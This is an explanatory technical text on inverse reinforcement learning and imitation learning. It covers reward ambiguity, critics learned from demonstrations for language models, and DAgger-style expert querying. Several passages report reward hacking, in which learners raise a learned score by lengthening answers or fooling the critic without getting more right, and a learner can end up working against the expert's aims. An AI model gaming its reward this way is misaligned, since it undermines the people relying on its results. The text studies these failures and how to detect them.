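Here the cellar has a potential of 4 and the other rooms have 0. The shaped reward is 2 for entering the cellar, twice as much as for entering the kitchen, and −4 for leaving the cellar. The −4 comes a step later, so it counts as −2 and cancels the 2. The potential added on arriving in any room likewise cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so shaping changes the total by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the expert does after starting at $s_0$.

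An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who always acts optimally. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the expert chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert chooses better actions. With $\beta=1$, the expert would go to the kitchen 73 per cent of the time under either the true reward or the shaped one, but 50 per cent of the time under the constant reward, so enough observations would rule out the constant reward.

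Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, determine exactly what remains ambiguous about the reward with unlimited data. Two kinds of change to the reward don't affect a Boltzmann-rational expert's behaviour. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average, and gives impossible outcomes any reward. Neither changes the ranking of policies, so the learner can use the inferred reward to judge its own imperfect attempts within the same environment. An expert who never errs reveals less. For example, if the hall also had a door to the garden, which that expert never used, nobody could tell whether the garden or the cellar was the worse choice.

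The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose someone puts a chair in the cellar, making it possible to stay there. Staying was impossible during the demonstrations, so they contain no evidence about its reward, and the learner might reasonably put it at 0. With the shaped reward, going to the cellar and staying is then worth 2, while going back and forth to the kitchen forever is worth $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\tfrac43$. The learner therefore stays in the cellar, which the expert always avoided. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if actions have different effects in enough situations in the new environment, the inferred reward there may be practically anything. Inverse reinforcement learning has its weakest guarantees in situations the expert never showed, where it is supposed to be most useful.

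### Aims and errors

So far, the learner has known how the expert turns aims into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that doesn't. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which represents everything that turns the person's aims into behaviour, including their biases. The learner knows the person's complete behaviour $\pi$ and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

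Any reward can explain the expert's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, however strange. The expert in the house might want to reach the kitchen and plan well. It might also want nothing and go there regardless, or want to avoid the kitchen and always choose the worst available action for that goal. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in this house and in every other.

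Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program for any pair that explains the behaviour needs only a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward, to produce the behaviour. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the behaviour. One has a planner that ignores its reward and always behaves as the expert does. Another has a reward of 1 for doing whatever the expert does and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.

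A realistic account of a person is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic pair would have to count this as an error, and also specify how strong the effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. That realistic pairs are more complicated is a conjecture, which they support with examples of this kind. They do prove, for any reasonable programming language, that turning both the reward and the planner upside down makes almost no difference to the length. If $-p$ is the planner that does with a reward what $p$ would do with its opposite, then

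$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so a person who pursues their aims fairly well is about as simple as one who has the opposite aims and pursues them fairly badly.

This matters little to a learner that only wants to imitate, because optimising a reward for doing whatever the expert does amounts to behavioural cloning. But a learner that wants to do better than the expert has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. If it picks an explanation that reverses the expert's goals, it will work against them as competently as it can.

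### A slightly wrong model of the expert

Designers usually choose a simple model of the expert, such as Boltzmann rationality, knowing that it isn't quite true. Some inaccuracies are harmless. For example, if the model sets the expert's rationality parameter to twice its true value, the learner infers rewards half as large, which leaves every ranking unchanged.

Other errors in the learner's assumptions can do great harm even when they are tiny. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for the discount factor. Suppose the expert in the house has a discount factor of 0.49 and the learner assumes 0.5. The learner considers a reward that gives 1 for entering the kitchen, 100 for entering the cellar and −200 for leaving the cellar. At 0.5, a trip to the cellar is worth $100-0.5\times200=0$, so the kitchen is better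 and the learner accepts the reward because it fits the demonstrations. But at the expert's own discount factor, the trip is worth $100-0.49\times200=2$, so an expert with this reward would go to the cellar instead of the kitchen.

If the discount factors differed by even less, a larger potential would have the same effect. The distance between rewards is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error can reach 0.5, where two rewards are almost unrelated. The error can be just as large when the learner is slightly wrong about what the expert's actions lead to. The discount factor is bound to be wrong for people, because they don't discount at a constant rate. Psychologists find that "hyperbolic" discounting, in which the rate falls as the delay grows, describes them better.

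These are worst cases, and a sensible learner would not first try a reward with a 100-point bonus for entering the cellar and a 200-point penalty for leaving it. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward, but their proof relies on rewards very close to zero everywhere, which they say may be rare. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the expert did cause large errors, but a more accurate model reduced them. So a better model is probably worth having, even though there is no theoretical guarantee that it will be good enough.

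### Ways to narrow the choice

One way to reduce this ambiguity is to assume more about the reward. If the reward in the house depends only on which room the expert enters, then both ways back to the hall must give the same reward. This rules out the shaped reward, which gives 0 for one and −4 for the other, but not the true reward. We still can't tell from the demonstrations whether the expert dislikes the hall, because the expert has to pass through it on every trip. Whether the expert dislikes it affects whether staying in the cellar would be a good idea.

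Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions needed to account for the expert's errors "normative", because they concern which aims are plausible for a person and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions and could not have learned them from any amount of observation. A designer can start the learner with the assumption that the expert is nearly rational and let it adjust that assumption to fit the data, but the result then depends on which starting assumption someone chose.

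Watching the expert in several environments also helps. If the expert still goes to the kitchen in a house with a chair in the cellar, the learner can reject the reward that made staying in the cellar attractive. To remove this kind of ambiguity completely, the learner might have to see the expert behave optimally under every possible set of rules about where actions lead. More environments don't necessarily help it tell the expert's aims from its errors, though, because an expert with the opposite aims that always chose the worst actions for achieving them would behave identically in every environment.

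The learner can also avoid committing itself to one reward. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives each candidate a probability, and updates it according to how well the candidate predicts the demonstrations:

$$P(R\mid\mathcal D)\ \propto\ P(\mathcal D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

Suppose that the learner in the house with the chair considers only the true reward and the shaped one, and that both give a reward of 0 for staying in the cellar. Going back and forth to the kitchen is worth $\tfrac43$ under either reward. Staying in the cellar is worth 2 if the shaped reward is right and 0 if it is wrong. A learner that maximises its expected reward will go to the kitchen unless it gives the shaped reward a probability above two thirds. A learner that had settled on the shaped reward would have gone straight to the cellar.

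But demonstrations can't change the odds between two rewards that predict them equally well, so those odds stay where the designer set them. In the extreme case, a learner that gives each reward the same probability as its exact opposite expects a total of zero from everything it could do, so it has no reason to prefer the kitchen to the cellar, however often it has watched the expert choose.

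## Rewards inferred from demonstrations in language models

A score for judging a language model's answers can be inferred from an expert's example answers alone. The score is often good enough to improve the model and to pick out its better attempts. But it measures how closely the model's answers resemble the expert's, and it can keep rising while the model gets no more questions right.

### The score inside a fine-tuned model

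*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned model is therefore a policy that also contains an implicit score for every token.

The situation $s$ is the text so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. Inverse Q-learning fits a number $Q(s,a)$ to each possible token, which stands for the reward for that token plus the value of the text it leads to. This determines both a policy and the value $V$ of any unfinished text:

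$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

If a token turns the text $s$ into $s'$, its reward is $Q(s,a)-V(s')$. The method looks for the $Q$ that makes the expert's total reward as large as possible compared with $V(s_0)$, the value of the prompt before the answer begins. For a demonstration of $T$ tokens, the difference is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\right]-V(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

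because the finished text has a value of zero and the other values combine with the $Q$ terms to give log-probabilities. The right-hand side is exactly what fine-tuning maximises. The proof requires that later tokens count as much as earlier ones, and that the method puts no extra penalty on large rewards.

A token's log-probability therefore equals its shaped reward, which is the original reward plus the potential term $V(s')-V(s)$. Training on these log-probabilities as rewards doesn't by itself add to what the model can do, because the policy that maximises them under the maximum-entropy objective is the fine-tuned model itself. Without the entropy term, training favours short answers, because a log-probability is never above zero and extra tokens can never raise the total.

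Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that the model gave the same token halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{final}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second half of training scores 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 scores −0.69. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for 5 hours of overtime. When Li and colleagues changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the score dropped at the wrong digit and barely changed for most other tokens. They don't report how often errors can be found this way.

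To train on the score, they had the fine-tuned model write new answers to the same 100,000 prompts and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring choices more likely. They did this with four models and tested each on three sets of prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The new models won 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons with the fine-tuned ones. Without the subtraction, they won 40 to 51 per cent, so they were usually worse than before. The gain therefore depends on the halfway checkpoint, which the proof of equivalence doesn't require.

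The theoretical guarantees are also weak for long answers. If the score can be wrong by up to $\delta$ per token, a gain of $m$ in the score of a $T$-token answer guarantees a gain of only $m-2T\delta$ in the underlying reward. With 500 tokens and an error of up to 0.01 per token, up to 10 points of the gain in score could be illusory.

### A critic that learns alongside the model

Many language models now reason at length before they answer, but example answers often come without the reasoning behind them. Fine-tuning such a model to give the expert's answer would require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid this with adversarial imitation, in which only the learner's final answer has to pass for the expert's, so the learner can learn its own way of reasoning.

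Each round of training has four steps:

1. The learner reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. A critic compares this answer with the expert's, reasons about both, and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.55 for a tie.
4. The learner earns 1 if the critic takes its answer for the expert's, 0 if the critic picks the real one, and 0.6 for a tie.

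The same language model acts as both learner and critic, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. With these rewards, which Cai and colleagues used for mathematical tasks, the critic does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55 per cent sure. If it could not declare a tie, it would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the learner's reward would be largely random.

One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the learner has to make 24 from four given numbers. A fine-tuned model solved 40.7 per cent of the puzzles, regardless of how many tokens it could use for reasoning. The adversarially trained model solved 33.1 per cent with 256 tokens of reasoning and 61.3 per cent with 4,096. It had learned to try a combination, check the result and try another, although none of the expert's answers had shown it how to search. In one case it found $48/(19-(11+6))$ on its twentieth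 attempt.

Cai and colleagues also trained models to write poems. GPT-5 rated the largest model's poem above the human poet's in 25.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.9 per cent after fine-tuning.

The critic remains useful after training, when there is no expert answer to compare with. Cai and colleagues had the learner write 16 answers to each problem in DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and had the critic choose between them in a knockout tournament. This raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. So example answers gave this model a usable judge of its own work, at least in mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case because DeepMath problems have definite answers, and the critic saw the correct one during training.

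Cai and colleagues took half of the critic's training cases from a store of the learner's past answers. Training was unstable without this store. The learner cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, until the critic labelled every comparison a tie. The smallest model then scored 35.4 per cent on DeepMath, about the same as after fine-tuning, compared with 41.3 per cent when the store was used.

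### Scoring the reasoning

If the demonstrations include the expert's reasoning, a critic can learn to score the reasoning too. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) tested this on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedReason) and multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro).

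A critic trained only to distinguish the expert's text from the learner's could rely on style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore gave their critic good and bad examples in both styles. The good examples were the expert's reasoning and any reasoning by the learner that reached the same final answer. The bad examples were the learner's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors, such as a changed number. The critic estimates the probability $D$ that a token belongs to a good example, and the token's reward is $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. The reward is 2.2 when $D$ is 0.9, zero when it is 0.5, and −2.2 when it is 0.1.

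They compared critics that scored every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last. Scoring only the last was usually best. The accuracies below (in per cent) are from Cai and colleagues for Countdown and DeepMath, and from Fanconi and colleagues, with last-token scoring, for the other tasks. The last column is for models trained with a verifier that had access to the correct answers.

| Task | Model | Fine-tuning | Learned critic | Verifier |
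|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on each of three tasks. Last-token scoring did worse than fine-tuning only in the two Llama results in the table, but its gains outside GSM8K were all under two points. Scoring every token sometimes led to very low accuracy, such as 38.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K.

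The critics also helped to choose between finished answers. Picking the one they scored highest out of 16 beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 cases, usually by a few points. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the model that had fallen to 38.4 per cent.

Fanconi and colleagues tested whether a critic could locate mistakes by planting one error in each of a set of correct solutions and looking for the sharpest drop in the score. The best every-token critic located 65.8 per cent of the errors to within one token, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. However, the planted errors were swapped operators and altered numbers, much like the errors the critics had trained on, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

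### When the reward rises and accuracy does not

A difference that hardly matters can dominate a critic's score, like the star in Christiano's video game. If the expert writes shorter sentences, for example, the learner can earn reward just by shortening its own.

Fanconi and colleagues measured how much their comparison of final answers helped prevent this. Without the comparison, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56 to 31 per cent, and the correlation between reward and correctness fell from 0.47 to 0.18. The comparison works because each GSM8K question has one right answer. In the prime-number quiz, it would have counted 23 as a bad answer because the expert had written 29.

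On MMLU-Pro, they tracked the learned reward, the critic's accuracy, and the learner's accuracy on held-out questions. A reward that rises without a lasting improvement on held-out questions is a sign of what they call "reward–task decoupling", which was more common when the critic scored more of the tokens. The critic's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it falls towards 50 per cent whether the learner becomes as good as the expert or finds a way to fool the critic.

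In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair short programs, using human repairs as the demonstrations. When the only reward came from a critic, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but fixed no more bugs. When the only reward came from running tests, it fixed more bugs but rewrote whole programs. Multiplying the critic's score by the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) produced small edits and raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent. Damani and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations show the size of an edit directly but its correctness only implicitly.

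Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, are more optimistic. They argue that superficial cues such as length and format stop helping the critic once the learner's answers match the expert's in those respects, so the critic has to rely on deeper differences. Their critic sees one answer at a time and estimates the probability that the answer came from the expert. This probability is the learner's only reward.

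Training with a critic matched training with a true verifier on multiplying four-digit numbers, writing arithmetic programs and working out chemical formulas. On the programming task, the largest critic, with 32 billion parameters, led to better results than the verifier after 4,000 training steps. But Bou and colleagues trained for longer with the critic than with the verifier, so the comparison doesn't show that training with the critic works better.

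These results are compatible with the bug-fixing experiment. Damani and colleagues used a critic of the same size as the learner, whereas Bou and colleagues found that larger critics and longer training helped. Numbers and formulas also leave little room for style, so a critic has few superficial cues to use. For medical research grants, Bou and colleagues measured success by how hard the generated abstracts were to tell from real ones. Scientists found them harder to spot than those of leading models, but a convincing abstract can still describe a study that wouldn't work.

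Even the mathematical successes, in which a critic supplied the reward, relied on known answers to choose the stopping point. Cai and colleagues and Fanconi and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on a separate set of questions, and Bou and colleagues reported the best held-out accuracy reached during training. Without a verifier to check answers, a designer who saw the learned reward rising would not know whether to continue training.

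### Rewards that people can read

People can more easily notice that a learner is exploiting a reward if they can see what the reward depends on. PARED, a method from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), restricts the critic to eight features of an answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. The critic is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their products, so anyone can read off its weights.

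The expert was GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 example answers, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own critic. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on these answers won 79.0 per cent of comparisons with its original version, as judged by another language model. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8 per cent.

Maximising only the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings scored lower than PARED, at 73.8 per cent, so the demonstrations seem to have taught the critic something about how to balance the features. But with a Gemma model, PARED scored 61.8 per cent and the ratings alone scored 75.9. The ratings also came from a model that could already judge answers, so the demonstrations were not the only source of judgement.

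When Wiliński and colleagues stopped updating the critic after its initial training, the Qwen model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the expert's averaged 532. The critic scored the learner's answer above the expert's in about 92 per cent of pairs, but the win rate was only 58.1 per cent. This happened because both critics gave credit for length, as their weights showed. Updating the critic during training kept the average near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7 per cent without updates. Removing the feature would have been harder with an ordinary neural critic.

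In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the inferred reward as a Python program. The model receives some expert attempts and some random ones, and writes several programs that should score the expert's higher. It then revises the more successful programs, guided by the cases they score worst, and the best versions go on to the next round. If necessary, a learner trains with the best program as its reward, and its attempts become new examples of what not to reward.

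On BabyAI, a set of tasks in a simple grid world, GRACE needed eight demonstrations per task. A learner trained on one program for many tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one trained on the true reward and 31 per cent for adversarial imitation with 2,000 demonstrations per task. GRACE probably needed so few demonstrations largely because of the language model's prior knowledge. Sapora and colleagues also made the goal easier to find by treating only the last moment of each expert attempt as a good example.

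A reward program can separate expert attempts from random ones perfectly and still be hard to learn from. In a task with two doors, a correct program left the learner stuck until the language model revised it to reward progress along the way. In another task, opening a matching door, the learner succeeded 35 per cent of the time with the inferred reward and 79 per cent with the true one.

GRACE also had trouble with a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers. Sapora and colleagues tested it on grid worlds, simulated bodies and phone apps, but not on written answers. Although a short program can check whether a door is open, it is hard to see how one could recognise a good legal argument.

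## Asking the expert when the learner is unsure

A learner with no trustworthy score for its own output may still notice that a situation is unlike anything in its demonstrations. It can then query the expert, which means asking what action the expert would take in that situation. Queries can prevent the compounding of errors that occurs in plain cloning, and under some assumptions they allow a learner to act even where a single mistake would be permanent. Queries take up the expert's time, and much of the research tries to use less of it.

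### Labelling the situations the learner gets into

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", doesn't wait for the learner to be unsure. Ross and colleagues have the expert label every situation the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let this policy act, and record the situations it meets.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

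If ALVINN's van had drifted 30 centimetres to the left, the driver would have labelled the resulting image "steer right", and the next policy would have been trained on that example. At the end of training, the designer keeps the policy that does best on a validation set.

The guarantee again depends on $u$, the most that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over. It also uses $\varepsilon_N$, the error rate of the best single candidate policy on all the situations that come up over $N$ rounds. With enough data in each round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies

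$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi_E)+uT\varepsilon_N+c$$

where $c$ doesn't grow with the horizon $T$. The proof treats each round as a test. A learner that retrains on everything so far does nearly as well, on average over the rounds, as the best single policy chosen with hindsight. In each round, the test consists of situations that the current policy itself brought about. So at least one policy must have a low error rate in its own situations, which is what cloning can't guarantee.

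Suppose $T=100$ and $\varepsilon_N=0.001$. If a mistake loses at most 2 points before the expert could recover, the middle term is 0.2 points, compared with a worst case of 10 for cloning at the same error rate. On a cliff road, where $u$ can be as large as 100, the middle term is also 10. DAgger therefore has no better guarantee than cloning when mistakes are irreparable, and it has to let the learner make those mistakes to collect the labels.

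The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ is small only if some candidate policy can match the expert in all the recorded situations, including unusual ones that poor early policies reached. Such a policy may not exist if the expert can see things the learner can't. Ross and colleagues also allow the expert's action to replace the learner's some of the time in early rounds, so that fewer labels go to situations that later policies never reach.

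Labelling takes a lot of time if the expert is a person. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) ran DAgger in a car-racing simulator and collected up to 390,000 examples in each round, which was practical because their expert was a program. At the simulator's 30 frames per second, that many examples would be more than three hours of driving.

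People also give worse labels when they aren't in control. In DAgger's simplest form, the expert turns a steering wheel that isn't connected to the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by watching how the car responds to them, which they can't do here. If control switches at random between the expert and the learner, the car seems to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect. In their simulated driving task, DAgger's policies became unstable in later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. They suspect this happened because the human labels had got worse.

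### When to hand over control

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict, without asking the expert, whether the learner's steering differs from the expert's by more than a set threshold. When it predicts a large difference, the expert drives, and only those situations go into the training data. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that it flagged about a fifth of the initial examples. The flagged images mostly showed other cars or the start of a sharp bend.

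A cloned policy with this safety network completed all its test laps, with the expert driving 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of training, the learner could complete the laps alone. Zhang and Cho argue that telling a crowded road from an empty one is easier than driving on it, so the safety network can be reliable where the driving network isn't. But the safety network also learned from examples, so it may be wrong about situations unlike any of them.

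Another way to detect unfamiliar situations is to train several networks on the same task and see whether they agree. Networks that start from different random settings usually give similar answers near their training examples and different ones elsewhere. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the learner act only if its networks agree closely and their average action is close to the expert's.

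They compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to balance. With closeness to the expert alone, the learner got control in scattered and often dangerous situations where its guess happened to be right. With agreement alone, it got control mainly near situations it had already seen. Agreement alone also worked better on HalfCheetah, the simulated running task, producing better learners for the same loss of performance during training.

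The closeness condition requires an action from the expert at every step, so EnsembleDAgger makes training safer without saving the expert much work. *CubeDAgger* (2025) mentions as an advantage that this arrangement reduces the delay while a person decides what to do.

Menda and colleagues use familiarity as a proxy for safety because they assume that experts avoid danger, but in some tasks experts can't avoid it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that moves a spoon close to someone's mouth. The robot may have seen this moment in every demonstration, but a small error there matters much more than a large one in mid-air.

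ThriftyDAgger therefore asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or the learner seems likely to fail from there. It estimates the chance of failure from earlier attempts, so it needs an outside signal, which pure imitation lacks, to show whether each attempt reached its goal. The user chooses how often the robot may ask, such as in 1 per cent of time steps, and the method uses past data to set its thresholds to match. It returns control to the robot only when the estimated risk is well below the level that triggered the request, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

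Hoque and colleagues compared several rules on a simulated task in which a robot arm must pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. One was LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that keeps the expert in control for longer. In HG-DAgger, a person decides when to take over. The third column gives the average number of expert actions per successful attempt during training.

| Method | The expert takes over when | Expert actions | Successes without help, out of 100 |
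|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | never | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | a network predicts a large difference from the expert | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | as above, but for longer | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | the person chooses to | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger, familiarity only | the networks disagree | 7.8 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | failure seems likely | 35.1 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | either of these happens | 43.6 | 73 |

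ThriftyDAgger's learner did best, but it also received more than twice as many expert actions as HG-DAgger's, so some of its lead may come from having more data. The extra data can't explain the whole lead, because the risk-only version received nearly as many expert actions as ThriftyDAgger and succeeded only 49 times. Risk estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, which may be why the familiarity check is also needed. When the expert could also help after training, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 20 attempts, and the risk-only version succeeded in 12.

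Interruptions also take the expert away from other work. In a second experiment, ten people each looked after three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the people found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the figures were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs, and with SafeDAgger they were 3.0 tasks and 18 pairs.

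### When the person decides

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the learner act, takes over when it gets into trouble, and steers back to safety before returning control. The learner trains only on the original demonstrations and the person's actions during these recoveries. The person has full control during a recovery, so the labels should be as good as those from ordinary demonstrations.

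Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for when the learner was too unsure to drive. The learner was a group of networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the person took over. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. They tested the trained learner in a simulator, where it had to weave between parked cars. When it started in situations above the threshold, it had 12 times as many collisions per metre as when it started below it, and it left the road 20 times as often. A person's sense of danger can therefore help to determine how much disagreement should count as a warning.

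Kelly and colleagues also tried the method on a real car with simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger learner had no collisions and never left the road, while the DAgger learner collided once and left the road once. They say this was too little driving to show much.

A takeover also carries information that a demonstration lacks, because it is a response to something the learner did. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) add in *Learning from Interventions* that the absence of a takeover is informative. If the expert lets a rally car carry on, its position and last action were presumably good enough, whereas a takeover implies that they weren't. Their learner fits a score to both kinds of evidence, and it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. The learner can then partly judge its own behaviour, but only by what the expert will tolerate.

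All this depends on an attentive supervisor. If the supervisor looks away and doesn't take over, the learner can't tell this from approval. Kelly and colleagues rule out their method for tasks in which people can't recognise and react to danger quickly. In the experiment with three robots, people using HG-DAgger had to watch all three at once and had no time for the card game. Even so, their robots completed only 5.1 tasks.

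### One attempt and no restarts

In these experiments, the learner can start again after a failure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider a learner that can never start again, even in training. A driver with only one car is in this position. So is a program that learns to write a sales representative's emails, because it can't restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation would cover everything clients might want.

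Their learner starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate models of the expert, each weighted by how plausible it is. Whenever the expert chooses an action, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The learner's own actions don't affect the weights, so it avoids the mistake of the sequence model that opened a box at random and took its own choice as evidence of where the prize was.

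The learner then ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model is kept if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number set by the designer. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the learner asks the expert with the remaining probability.

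| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Lowest of all three** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.3** |
| **Lowest of models 1 and 2** | **0.6** | **0.2** | **0.1** | **0.9** |

While the learner is still considering all three models, it takes each action with probability 0.1 and asks the expert with probability 0.7. Once it has ruled out model 3, it asks with probability 0.1. How soon it rules out model 3 depends on $\alpha$. If the models start with equal weights and the expert answers "A" every time, this takes two answers when $\alpha=0.05$ and four when $\alpha=0.001$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the learner more cautious, but it also makes it ask the expert more often.

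An ordinary Bayesian learner would average the models instead. At the start it would take action C a third of the time, even if model 1 is right and the expert takes it only one time in ten. Taking the lowest value prevents this. As long as the true model is among those the learner keeps, the learner never chooses an action by itself more often than the expert would. If it asks with probability $q$, the overall probability of action $a$, including the times when the expert chooses it, is

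$$\min_m m(a)+q\,\pi_E(a)\ \le\ (1+q)\,\pi_E(a)$$

where $m$ runs over the remaining models. If model 1 is right and $q=0.1$, action C happens with probability 0.11 instead of 0.10. An action that the expert never takes doesn't happen at all. But over a long run the small excesses can multiply, so $q$ has to shrink.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the cube of the query probability $q$, summed over all time steps, has a finite expected total. The learner may go on asking forever, but less and less often. For example, if $q$ fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, the learner would make about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

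They also show that the learner's chance of ever discarding the true model is at most $\alpha$ divided by that model's starting weight. For example, if the starting weight is one in a million, an $\alpha$ of one in a hundred million keeps this chance to at most 1 per cent. If the learner keeps the true model, its behaviour converges to the expert's, and any event that would be extremely unlikely with the expert in charge is also unlikely with the learner in charge.

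This last result applies to any event, including disasters that nobody thought to describe in advance. Other theories of imitation assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Cohen and colleagues object that an expert who makes sure something never happens might have an arbitrarily good reason.

The theorems make no assumptions about how the world works, but they do require the true model of the expert to be on the list and $\alpha$ to be smaller than that model's starting weight, which the designer has to estimate. The result about unlikely events also requires the world and the expert to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computational model is likely to match a real person exactly. They hope that a close match would be enough, but they haven't proved it.

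The bounds in the theorems are also very loose. With the three models above, equal starting weights and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound on an unwanted event is informative, even over ten steps, only if the expert's own chance of causing the event is far below one in $10^{100}$. If the expert's chance is exactly zero, the learner's is zero too, as long as the learner keeps the true model. The bound on the number of queries is similarly loose, because it grows with the cube of $1/\alpha$.

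In practice, the learner may do much better than this. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each client wants a certain mix of features, such as a Michelin star every time or vegetarian options on two nights out of three, and leaves if the recommendations clearly don't fit. The learner had about half a million models of the agent, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. It handled roughly 12,000 requests per run and asked the agent about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the learner's models included the true one, and the clients' tastes never changed.

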